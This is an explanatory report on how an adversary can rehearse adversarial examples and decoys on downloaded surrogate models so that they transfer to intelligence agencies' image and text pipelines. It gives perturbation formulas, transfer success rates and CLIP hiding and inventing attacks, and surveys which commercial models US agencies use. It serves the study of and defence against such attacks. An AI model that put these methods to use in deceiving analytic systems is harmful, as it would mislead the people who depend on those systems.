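# Rehearsing deception of intelligence analysis on shared commercial and open-source AI models

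## How a deception is tested on one AI model and used against another

Intelligence agencies collect more photographs, messages and recordings than their analysts can examine, so software now does much of the first sorting. The analytic pipeline is the chain of programs that filters, labels, translates or summarises collected material before a human analyst sees it, or instead of one. Parts of the pipeline increasingly use foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that customers reuse for many tasks. Some are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and run them without supervision. Others are closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the owner's service and never see the parameters. An agency can also make a custom model, either from scratch or by fine-tuning, which means training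 an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Because many of these models, or close relatives of them, are on sale or free to all, an adversary may be able to rehearse a deception by testing it on its own model and seeing what output it produces before the agency receives anything.

Suppose a state keeps missile launchers at an airfield that it describes as civilian. It expects a foreign agency to get a satellite photograph of the site from a commercial archive, and it has a way to doctor the archive's copy. It has no access to the agency's software, so its technicians download an open-weight image model, test altered versions of the photograph on it, and release one that the model labels "civilian". They test a planted document in the same way, redrafting a forged memo until a downloaded language model summarises it as they want. The technicians see results only from the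 downloaded model, called the surrogate model, and not from the agency's model, called the target model.

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, describes this practice in ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In the technique it calls *Verify Attack*, an adversary tests an attack on an offline copy of the target, or with a few inputs to the target's public interface, and carries it out later, when they choose. They may test the attack digitally before carrying it out physically. MITRE warns that victims may find this testing hard to detect. An adversary without a copy can use a stand-in. The cheapest kind is an off-the-shelf model, which MITRE lists under *Use Pre-Trained Model*.

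### Altering an image by calculation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a model misreads it. The usual way to make one relies on the gradient. An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each possible label. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score would change if each pixel value alone were raised slightly, which tells an attacker whether to raise or lower each value. Computing the gradient directly requires the model's parameters, which the attacker has only for the surrogate.

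The perturbation budget is the largest change that the attacker allows to any pixel value. Digital images commonly store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, uses the common budget of 16/255. Let x be the original image, y its correct label, f the model, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that maximizes L(f(x′), y) while keeping every pixel value within the budget of its value in x. The standard procedure computes the gradient of the loss, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. The review ordinarily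 uses ten steps of 1.6/255 each.

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the input on a surrogate model and then uses it on the target model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) assumes a strict version, in which the attacker has full access to one or more surrogates but sends the target no queries during preparation. A query is one input sent to a model whose output the attacker can see.

Almost any wrong label will hide the launchers, so the attack can be untargeted, meaning that it only has to make the model wrong. Making an empty field look like a missile base requires a targeted attack, which has to produce one particular wrong label. This is harder, and Wang and colleagues allow it 300 steps instead of ten. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the target model errs as the attacker wanted, but researchers count it differently. Wang and colleagues count every wrong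 label that the target assigns to an altered image. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, count only images that both models had labelled correctly before the change and that the surrogate then got wrong. The second rule excludes the target's ordinary mistakes and the attacker's failures on the surrogate, so it can give a higher or lower rate than the first for the same attack.

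### A worked example with four features

A toy example shows why an attack developed on a surrogate model might also work on the target. Suppose each model describes a photograph with four numbers, called features. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and labels the photograph "military" if the total is positive. The surrogate's weights are (1, −1, 1, 1) and the target's are (1, −1, 1, −1). Both totals start at 0.3, so both models correctly label the photograph "military".

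The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights. The attacker sees only the surrogate's weights and moves each feature by 0.2 against the sign of its weight, so the first, third and fourth features go down and the second goes up. Each move lowers the surrogate's score by 0.2, for a total drop of 0.8, to −0.5. On the target, three of the moves lower the score by 0.2 each and the other raises it by 0.2, so the score falls by 0.4, to −0.1. The label flips on both models, though only narrowly on the target.

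| Model | Weights | Score before | Change | Score after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 1, −1, 1, 1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 | civilian |
| Target sharing three signs | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | civilian |
| Target sharing two signs | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | military |
| Target sharing one sign | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.3 | +0.4 | 0.7 | military |

If the weights are all of equal size, the target's score falls by the budget multiplied by the difference between the number of signs it shares with the surrogate and the number it opposes. If the target shares two signs out of four, its score does not change. If it shares only one, its score rises, and the photograph looks more military to it than before. The attacker cannot tell these cases apart by testing on the surrogate, because the surrogate's result is the same in all of them.

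The size of the push also matters. If the attacker had moved each feature by only 0.1, the surrogate's score would have dropped to −0.1 and its label would have flipped, but the score of the target that shares three signs would have dropped only to 0.1, leaving its label correct. An attacker who stops at the first success on the surrogate may therefore stop too early. A second surrogate also helps. If the two surrogates have opposite signs for the fourth feature, the attacker can leave it alone and push the other three by 0.2, which lowers the score by 0.6 on both surrogates and on any other model of this kind that shares those three signs. Attacks that use several surrogates at once are one of the six classes in Wang and colleagues' review.

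Real images have far more than four features, which favours the attacker. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if an input has n features, the weights have average size m, and each feature moves by ε, the score shifts by ε × m × n. The shift grows with the number of features even though no single feature moves any further. If there are 1,000 features with weights of 1 or −1 and each moves by 0.01, the surrogate's score shifts by 10. The score of a target that agrees with the surrogate on only 550 of the 1,000 signs still shifts by 1, more than three times the shift needed for the toy photograph.

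### The discovery of adversarial examples and transfer

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces research on deliberately misleading learning systems to theoretical work in 1988 and studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups, one led by Battista Biggio and the other by Christian Szegedy, independently used gradients to find misleading inputs for neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In one demonstration they altered a set of photographs almost invisibly, and a leading image classifier of the day labelled every one an ostrich.

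Szegedy and colleagues also discovered transfer, which they had not expected: images altered to fool one network can fool another. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves, trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one network on the second, and altered test images just enough that one of the first-half networks got them all wrong. The other first-half network then got 26.2% of the altered images wrong. The second-half network got 5.9% wrong, against 2.4% under random noise of about the same strength. When the researchers strengthened the alterations by some 40% on average, these error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that strength still caused under 3%. For images altered to fool the other first-half network, the gap between shared and separate training data was small at the lower strength (6.25% against 5.1%) and wide at the higher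 one (96% against 22%).

Goodfellow and colleagues developed a fast method that takes a single gradient step, and most later attacks build on it. It raised a simple classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling a handwritten 3 from a 7. Two 2016 papers then used transfer to attack systems whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent synthetic images to a remote commercial classifier, used the labels it returned to train a substitute, and built adversarial examples on the substitute. The remote classifier got most of these wrong. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested transfer between different types of model, again on digits, and found that it was common but that some types were fooled much more often than others. A decision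 tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests, misread between 47% and 89% of the examples built on other types of model, while a deep neural network misread between 1% and 38%.

### Why transfer depends on shared features

Two influential explanations of transfer give different causes. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave much like weighted sums, and that networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights. They tested this with altered digits. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got a digit wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. With a less linear network, the agreement was 54.3%. Such agreement matters most for targeted attacks, which need the target to make one particular mistake.

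Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the cause to the training data. Standard sets of training images contain patterns that predict the label well, but people cannot make sense of these patterns and a tiny change to an image can reverse them. A model trained for accuracy learns them, and models that two developers train on similar images can be expected to learn many of the same ones. Both accounts imply that a rehearsed attack should carry over to the extent that the surrogate and target rely on the same features.

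Measurements by Tramèr and colleagues fit this. For two networks trained on digits, an image had to move an average of 1.64 units in the direction of an attack before the first network's label changed. The second network's label changed at a point only 0.32 units away from there. A push of five units went well past both points, like the overshoot in the four-feature example but on a larger scale.

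The same paper describes a case in which attacks fail to transfer. Tramèr and colleagues took two classifiers, a linear one and a slightly more complex quadratic one, each over 98% accurate at telling 3s from 7s. Attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then added a marker to two central pixels of every image, with opposite signs for a 3 and matching signs for a 7. The linear classifier cannot use such a marker, but the quadratic one came to depend on it. Each remained easy to attack, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other. A model can therefore be vulnerable to direct attack and still resist attacks developed on a particular surrogate. It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory, since the marker was artificial and the paper leaves open whether any natural data behave this way.

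*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) narrows down what models need to have in common for a deception to transfer. It compares changes to the input image with changes to a classifier's internal representations, the intermediate numbers it computes before giving an answer. Both kinds of change fooled the classifier they were developed on. The image changes also fooled other classifiers, but the internal changes almost never did. Two models can therefore respond to the same patterns in a photograph while encoding them quite differently.

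In Wang and colleagues' tests, attacks worked better between models of similar design. A basic repeated-step attack built on one convolutional network, an older standard design, succeeded 36.5% of the time on another convolutional network and 7.5% of the time on a vision transformer, a newer design. A later refinement raised those figures to 84.6% and 46.3%. Many current products also share components, such as the vision encoder, which turns an image into the numbers the rest of the model works on. CLIP is the best-known public family of these encoders. Products that contain the same encoder have a large set of features in common, even if they have different names.

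A deception that works on one model may fail on another. MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer* says success depends on the surrogate models being "close enough" to the target, but gives no measure of closeness. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) calls the lack of any guarantee of success an important disadvantage of transfer attacks, and one that other known attacks without inside access generally share.

### What the attacker can see

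The attacker's knowledge of the target largely determines how close a surrogate they can find. A white-box attacker knows the target's parameters, a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and see the outputs, and a no-box attacker has neither kind of access. These definitions vary between authors. NIST's definition of white-box also includes knowledge of the training data, and it uses "grey-box" for partial knowledge, such as the design of a model without its parameters. Wang and colleagues class transfer attacks as black-box even when the attacker sends no queries. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li and Guo, 2020) uses a stricter definition of no-box than the one here, in which the attacker also lacks the training set and has only some tens of example images of the right general kind.

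The state with the airfield has white-box access to its surrogate and, as far as it can tell, no-box access to the target. If the agency runs the same open-weight model unchanged, the state has white-box access to the target without knowing it. Fine-tuning by the agency would make the target differ somewhat from the surrogate.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) describes another kind of attacker, who can gather examples of a model's inputs and outputs but cannot choose the inputs. An adversary who watches how an agency reacts to ordinary material is in roughly this position, provided the agency gives some sign, deliberate or not, of how it read that material.

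### Lies and decoys that nobody optimised

Ordinary deceptions, such as inflatable launchers, camouflage nets and forged memos, long predate AI, but people can also rehearse them on a model, without computing gradients. The maker of a decoy can photograph it, run the picture through a surrogate model, read the label and improve the paintwork. MITRE's *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts* allows for this by including, among the uses of a surrogate, testing existing attacks without touching the target. The surrogate may also be a detector, a model that judges whether an image, recording or text is synthetic or manipulated. Optimised perturbations and ordinary deceptions both count as rehearsed if someone tried them on a model first, but they succeed and fail for different reasons.

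An optimised perturbation misleads the model but not a person, so an analyst who opens the doctored photograph will still see launchers. A decoy has to convince the analyst too, which makes human review a weaker safeguard against it. Decoys probably also transfer between models more easily. A good inflatable launcher has the outline and shadow of a real one, which any accurate model has to use, whereas a perturbation may rely on brittle patterns that only some models learned. For the same reason, the decoy's maker learns less from the rehearsal, beyond catching a clumsy mistake.

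The two also require control over different things. Chakraborty and colleagues divide such a system into data collection, conversion to digital form, processing by the model and the action that follows. A pixel-by-pixel perturbation requires access to the file after collection, as in the doctored archive. If the agency's own satellite takes the picture, the state can control only what is on the ground. Calculated patterns can also be made into physical objects, and NIST cites printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition and stickers that misled a road-sign classifier. Such patterns have to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting and the limits of the camera, while a change to a stored file does not.

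Most of the attacks that investigators have detected used crude methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that thieves use to collect passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing perturbations. ID.me, a company that checks identities for American state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to defeat its face checks in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. According to US prosecutors, one man later used wigs to get past the same company's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These attackers were criminals after money, who could easily try again and could usually see whether they had succeeded. An intelligence service has better engineers and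 may get only one attempt, with no visible result, so it could well choose different methods.

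## Which commercial and open models intelligence agencies use

Since 2025, American officials have often discussed how much AI their intelligence agencies use, but rarely which model they use for which job. Public information comes mostly from speeches, congressional testimony, company announcements and the trade press, and very little of it concerns other countries.

News reports tend not to distinguish between three uses of AI models. An office assistant drafts memos and fills in forms. An analyst's tool searches, sorts or summarises collected material for a person who then judges it. An unaided pipeline labels material before anyone looks at it, and sometimes no one does. A doctored photograph or forged memo can mislead an analyst's tool or an unaided pipeline, since both take in material that an adversary may have planted. An office assistant works mostly on the department's own paperwork,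 where a foreign state would find it much harder to plant anything.

The officials and reporters cited below give evidence that agencies have adopted models, but they describe no case in which planted material deceived a deployed system. The lack of reported cases proves little either way, because an agency that caught such a deception would have good reasons not to disclose it, and an agency that missed one would not know about it.

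### GenAI.mil and office work

GenAI.mil, the US defence department's portal for commercial chatbots, has the largest usage figures. The department opened it in December 2025 with a government edition of Google's Gemini, which CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) presented as the first of several "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. By May 2026, 1.3 million people had used the portal, sending more than 57 million prompts and uploading over 6.9 million documents (CDO Magazine, 2026). Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) put the number of users at almost 1.7 million at the start of July.

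Officials gave two different figures for the portal's users in late September. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that one official told a conference that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026) reported an official figure of more than 2 million in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The 1.7 million figure matches the July total, so it was probably out of date.

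On August 31 the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, joining Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) notes that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified material, and that the department expects people to use ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, for example to fill in travel forms. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* lists similar work, such as summarising policy documents, reviewing contracts and producing compliance checklists.

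The figure of two million users is therefore almost no help in estimating how much planted material a model reads. The NSA and several other intelligence agencies belong to the defence department, so some of their staff may be among the users, but the published totals do not separate them. Office work and analysis also sometimes overlap. CDO Magazine describes functions that search the web and answer questions from files the user uploads. An analyst who uploads a foreign ministry's statement and asks for a summary is using an office assistant for analysis, which no usage count would show.

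The distinction may become even less clear as the same models move to classified networks. James Mazol, the official who gave the lower figure, said that the department would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into its most restricted programmes. Goargula AI News (2026), a news digest and so a weaker source, names eight suppliers for this work: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Mazol contrasted the new models with the "homebrew, bespoke models" that an Air Force laboratory and others had built earlier, when roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. For general-purpose work, at least, the department has been moving from models it built itself to models the public also uses, or close variants of them.

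### Tools that help analysts

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has given the clearest account of how AI could help analysts. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, described AI "coworkers" that the agency plans to build into its analysis software over the coming years. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that these tools would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards, and flag trends for people to review. Ellis said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Under the plan, officers would within a decade manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

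An adversary could do more to manipulate a tool that flags trends than one that corrects an analyst's prose, because the trend tool reads incoming reports, which might include a forgery, while the other works on the analyst's own words. Ellis did not say which model does either job, but he said the CIA wanted several suppliers so that no single company could constrain it.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and electronic signals, including those from radars and weapons systems. The head of its cybersecurity directorate, David Imbordino, said in September 2026 that it was "looking at how to use an AI" to triage far more of this material. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) adds that analysts will probably soon use such tools to compare scattered pieces of information, which can now take days or weeks. Imbordino's remarks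 don't show how much of the sorting AI already does.

The director of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, said in Scolese (2026), *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World’s Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*, that analysts already have object detection "across hundreds of classes" within their ordinary software, along with generative AI that summarises large volumes of data. The office was also introducing agents built on language models. It wants software that combines several streams of reporting, picks out activity of interest and alerts people to it, and "collection agents" that monitor gaps in knowledge and help direct satellites to fill them. If planted material misled such an agent, the mistake could affect where satellites look next as well as what an analyst reads.

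Scolese came closer to discussing deception than most officials do. He said that adversaries keep developing sophisticated ways to camouflage what they have and do, and that data-fusion software often works from measurements obscured deliberately or by nature. The office cannot always check the results immediately. He also called the difficulty of explaining a model's output a major concern, but he did not name any models.

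There is even less public evidence about the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the armed forces. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) lists it with the CIA and NSA among agencies that plan to use more AI soon, but such a plan does not give an adversary a model to download and test.

### What the NSA means by access

In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not say which companies the agency was talking to or which models it was using, so his remark does not show that every well-known model already reads intercepts. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" might mean using a model through its owner's service, running a copy on government machines, or having a model to test the security of classified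 networks. These arrangements matter for planted evidence only if analysts use the model on collected material. Kosiba promised that people would double- and triple-check what models produce, but he was talking about compliance with surveillance law, not about checking whether a source is lying.

The best-documented commercial model at the NSA is Mythos, which Anthropic at first withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using it. In June, Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) summarised a newspaper report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to put Mythos to use. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cited two anonymous sources in reporting that some NSA analysts learned later that month that they were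 losing Mythos 5, the newest version, after the Trump administration restricted its export. One source thought the agency might keep earlier versions under older arrangements. By late August the administration had lifted the restrictions.

The episode made headlines because it showed that a dispute between a company and a government can deprive a spy agency of a tool. It has less bearing on deception, because the reported uses were hacking and defence against it. According to Defense One's August account, which drew on the New York Times, the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. None of these reports describes Mythos sorting intercepted messages or judging documents.

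Britain is the only good example from outside the United States. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts had said they could use Mythos through the country's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. This means a second country's intelligence services had access to the same commercial model, but not necessarily that they used it for intelligence analysis. Given the institute's role, they were at least as likely to be evaluating the model.

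### Maven and the automatic labelling of imagery

The strongest evidence that intelligence agencies use software to label collected material comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. Its main system grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon effort to use machine learning for a first review of drone video and other imagery that analysts had no time to watch. Two systems now carry the Maven name. NGA Maven finds objects in images and video. Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon's chief AI office runs, shares many kinds of military data. Harper puts the number of Maven Smart System users at more than 100,000, but that figure does not measure how many people check NGA Maven's labels.

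NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* ("GEOINT" is intelligence from imagery and maps) says that Maven automatically detects, identifies and characterises objects, directs analysts to unusual activity, and feeds its detections into other platforms. A former director of the agency explained in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that detection serves different purposes. To warn of an attack, the agency looks for changes from what it has previously seen at a place, while to pick targets it has to tell an enemy's equipment from everything else. A state that wants to defeat the warning system therefore has to make its airfield look normal compared with the agency's own archive, which no downloaded model contains.

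Most of these labels still go to a human analyst. Bredenkamp (2026), testifying to Congress as the agency's director, said that analysts use Maven's detections to triage images quickly. But an analyst who triages by detections gives less attention to images that have none, so human review is a better safeguard against invented objects than against hidden ones. If the software reports a launcher in an empty field, someone will probably look and see that the field is empty, but if it misses the launchers at the airfield, the photograph may go into storage unseen. The pressure to rely on the software will also grow, since Bredenkamp expects the agency's intake of data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

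In some cases the agency has removed the person entirely. In June 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a standard notice for products that are "100 percent machine-generated", some of which reach the highest levels of government. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* explains that the notice specifies whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the product. Automatically distributing a human analyst's finding adds little new risk of deception, whereas automatic interpretation is a fully unaided pipeline. The agency has not published how many products are of each kind. Whitworth also said that a person may still need to check the model's work in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, so the fully automatic products may be concentrated where mistakes do less harm, though he did not say that they were.

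### Whose models the NGA uses

Officials have been fairly open about the agency's dependence on industry. Its deputy director, Brett Markham, said in May 2026 that it "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build frontier models from scratch, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). That spring the agency invited companies to submit computer-vision models for accreditation. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a 90-day process to validate the models for national security work, which could give firms that pass an edge in winning contracts. Those firms would therefore have good reason to advertise their accreditation.

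The agency also buys finished analysis. SpaceNews' *National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to open programs to more vendors* describes a programme called Luno, through which companies use AI to derive intelligence from satellite imagery and sell it to the agency. The model that analyses an image may therefore run on a contractor's computers, and a deception could succeed there before any government software is involved.

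MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in year of AI, Whitworth says* (2025) reports that Whitworth said in May 2025 that the agency was starting to train "the best industry models" on its own past reporting. This is the best public evidence that an intelligence agency fine-tunes commercial models. Past reporting is largely text, so the remark probably concerns language models more than Maven's detectors. For the detectors, the agency's web page reproduces news of a plan to spend more than $700 million on labelling images to train vision models. An adversary may be able to buy a model from the same supplier, but would not have those labels.

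### What outsiders can learn

Contracts and company announcements usually reveal the supplier, sometimes the product, and occasionally the version. Defense One reported in August that OpenAI had made GPT-5.6 available to federal customers a month after its public release. An adversary can learn from this what agencies could buy, but not what any one of them runs. Even a supplier's name may not show whether an agency is buying AI models. According to Collins, the CIA's new office for dealing with companies has engaged with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX, but between them these firms also sell cloud computing, servers and satellite services.

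Public disputes also reveal which companies supply the agencies. Vincent reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's actions in August 2026. Anyone following the news would have learned that Claude was on those systems and was supposed to be removed. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly. GenAI.mil went from one family of models to three in under nine months, and parts of the NSA lost and regained access to Mythos 5 within one summer.

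Job notices can name the software or skills that an agency needs. Developers often publish documentation on a model's design, training and test results. Agencies also publish some research. A 2025 issue of the NSA's journal, The Next Wave, introduces a method the agency developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Johns Hopkins University for recognising AI-written text. Its publication does not show that the NSA runs the method on incoming documents.

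Open-weight models are the hardest to trace because an agency can download one without signing a contract or telling the developer. None of the officials quoted here named an open-weight model used to read collected material. Goargula AI News lists Nvidia, which has released open-weight models, as a supplier, but does not specify which Nvidia products the Pentagon will use. Kosiba's "all the models" would presumably include open-weight ones. We can therefore say confidently from the public record that agencies use commercial models, but can only guess that they use open ones.

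### What usually stays hidden

Knowing the supplier leaves an adversary well short of knowing the pipeline. Five details matter most, and agencies rarely publish any of them.

| Detail | Meaning | Effect on a rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact release of the model, and when the agency changes it | Two releases with the same name may read the same input differently |
| Fine-tuning | Whether the agency did any, and on what data | The target may rely on features that the public model ignores |
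| Prompts | Standing instructions to a language model | A model told to summarise a memo may accept what it would question if told to look for forgery |
| Preprocessing | Resizing, cropping, compression or translation before the model sees the input | Small, calculated changes to pixels may not survive |
| Thresholds | The score at which the pipeline reports a detection | A partly hidden object may or may not reach an analyst |

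Whether the deception works can depend on the agency's reporting threshold. Suppose the state with the airfield alters its photograph until the surrogate's score for "launcher" falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the agency's model gives the same score. If the agency reports everything above 0.5, the launchers go unreported. If it reports everything above 0.3, an analyst gets an alert. An agency that worries more about missing launchers than about false alarms would choose the lower threshold, but the state cannot look up which threshold the agency uses.

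Some of the secrecy is deliberate. The NGA would not let Breaking Defense publish the full wording of its notices on machine-made products. Test results may also be getting scarcer. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that it had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Those findings would have helped all kinds of outsiders, including researchers who look for weaknesses to fix them.

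## The view that shared models let attackers rehearse offline

An agency can keep its model's version, settings and training data secret, but some researchers think this protects it less than it seems to. They argue that few organisations can train the best AI models, so agencies reuse models that someone else trained, and an adversary can guess which ones. Even if the guess is wrong, an attack prepared on one model will often work on another. Because the adversary rehearses on its own computers, the agency gets no warning.

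Three researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), give the fullest version of this argument in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* and support it with experiments on the open image models of the day. They did not claim to describe any agency's system. The steps about cost and secrecy are well established, but most of the disagreement is over the steps about guessing and wrong guesses, which are much less certain.

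### Few developers, many users

Foundation models cost so much to train that developers have to spread the expense over many uses, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) explains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, finds that a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised this possibility earlier, but its main concern was that the same model might treat the same people unfairly wherever it was used.

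Intelligence agencies clearly reuse commercial models, but it is only a guess that they also use open-weight ones, which an adversary could copy exactly.

In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Comiter (2019) expected armed forces to create a similar problem for themselves. Military datasets are expensive to collect, so different branches would share them, and a single theft could help an enemy attack every system trained on them. Comiter also warned of "monocultures", in which many companies buy the same model from one supplier and one successful attack works against all of them. But a specialist supplier may be able to spend more on protecting its model than each customer could spend alone.

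### Guessing from download counts

Inkawhich and colleagues used download figures from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, to argue that an adversary could guess which model a target uses. On June 9, 2023, they looked up the ten most downloaded models for "zero-shot" image classification, in which the user types in a list of labels and the model picks the best match without further training. A few models, led by a version of OpenAI's CLIP, had far more downloads than the rest. The two main developers, OpenAI and LAION, both used variants of one standard design, the vision transformer. An adversary could start with the popular models and attack several at once in case one guess was wrong.

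The choice of models is wider now. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted almost 2.7 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in February 2026. That figure overstates the variety, since many repositories hold repackaged or adapted versions of other models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which covered June 2020 to August 2025, found that downloads from the site became less concentrated after 2022, then more concentrated again in 2025 as the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models gained a larger share. Even so, about half of all downloads were spread across 2,875 models. Only some of these would suit any one job, such as labelling photographs, but the list is still much longer than the ten models of 2023.

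Download counts are also weak evidence about any particular user. *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that a large organisation may download a model once and then run that copy indefinitely, while automated software downloads the same files repeatedly. An intelligence agency that copies a model onto a closed network would add very little to the count. How popular a model appears also depends on the measure used. When Wu and colleagues ranked some 67,000 models by downloads and by users' "likes", the correlation between the rankings was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

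Checking a guess about which model an agency uses is also difficult, because methods for recognising a hidden model from its answers require sending it inputs, which an outsider cannot do with an agency's system. Even with that access, existing methods can confuse two products that share a language model but have different vision encoders, according to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). The encoder matters most to someone planning to doctor a photograph. There is no public evidence that an adversary could reliably identify an agency's model.

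### Hiding an object and inventing one

Suppose a system sorts satellite photographs under a few labels, such as "launcher", "hangar" and "aircraft". Its foundation model has learned about far more than these, so the system also needs a way to reject images that fit none of the labels. Inkawhich and colleagues assumed that it would use a filter called an out-of-distribution detector, which rejects any image that doesn't match a label well enough. They designed one attack to make the filter reject a real object and another to make it accept a false one.

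The hiding attack works on the vision encoder, f. One can picture the numbers that f produces for an image x as an arrow pointing in some direction. The attacker looks for a small change δ that minimises

cos(f(x + δ), f(x)),

the cosine of the angle between the new arrow and the old one. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The attacker does not need to know the system's labels, because moving the image far enough from its starting point will usually spoil whatever match it had. A photograph of launchers at the airfield would then match nothing on the list, and the software would treat it as being of no interest.

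The inventing attack starts with random noise. CLIP turns phrases into arrows as well as images, so the attacker can compute an arrow t for "this is a photo of a launcher" and look for the change that maximises

cos(f(x + δ), t) − 0.25 × cos(f(x + δ), f(x)).

The first term pulls the image towards the phrase. The second pushes it away from the original noise, which the researchers found made the attack transfer better. The attacker needs the name of one label but no example pictures.

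### How well the attacks worked

The researchers used eight CLIP models and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They built the hiding attack on two of LAION's models and tested it on the other six. On a task of recognising cat and dog breeds, it cut the average accuracy of those six from about 91% to 7.9%. When the researchers added DINOv2, a Meta model trained only on images, to the models used to build the attack, accuracy fell to 4.0%. In both cases the filter rejected more than 96% of the altered pictures, although its threshold was set to reject only 5% of ordinary ones.

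The attack was weaker on some other tasks. On one with 20 categories of general images, the same two sets of surrogates reduced average accuracy to 25.8% and 20.5%. The attack's success also depended on the target model's design. Of the six unseen models in the pet test, the four vision transformers still answered between 3.3% and 6.0% correctly, while the two ConvNeXt models answered 10.6% and 19.7% correctly. Most of the gain from adding DINOv2 came from these two.

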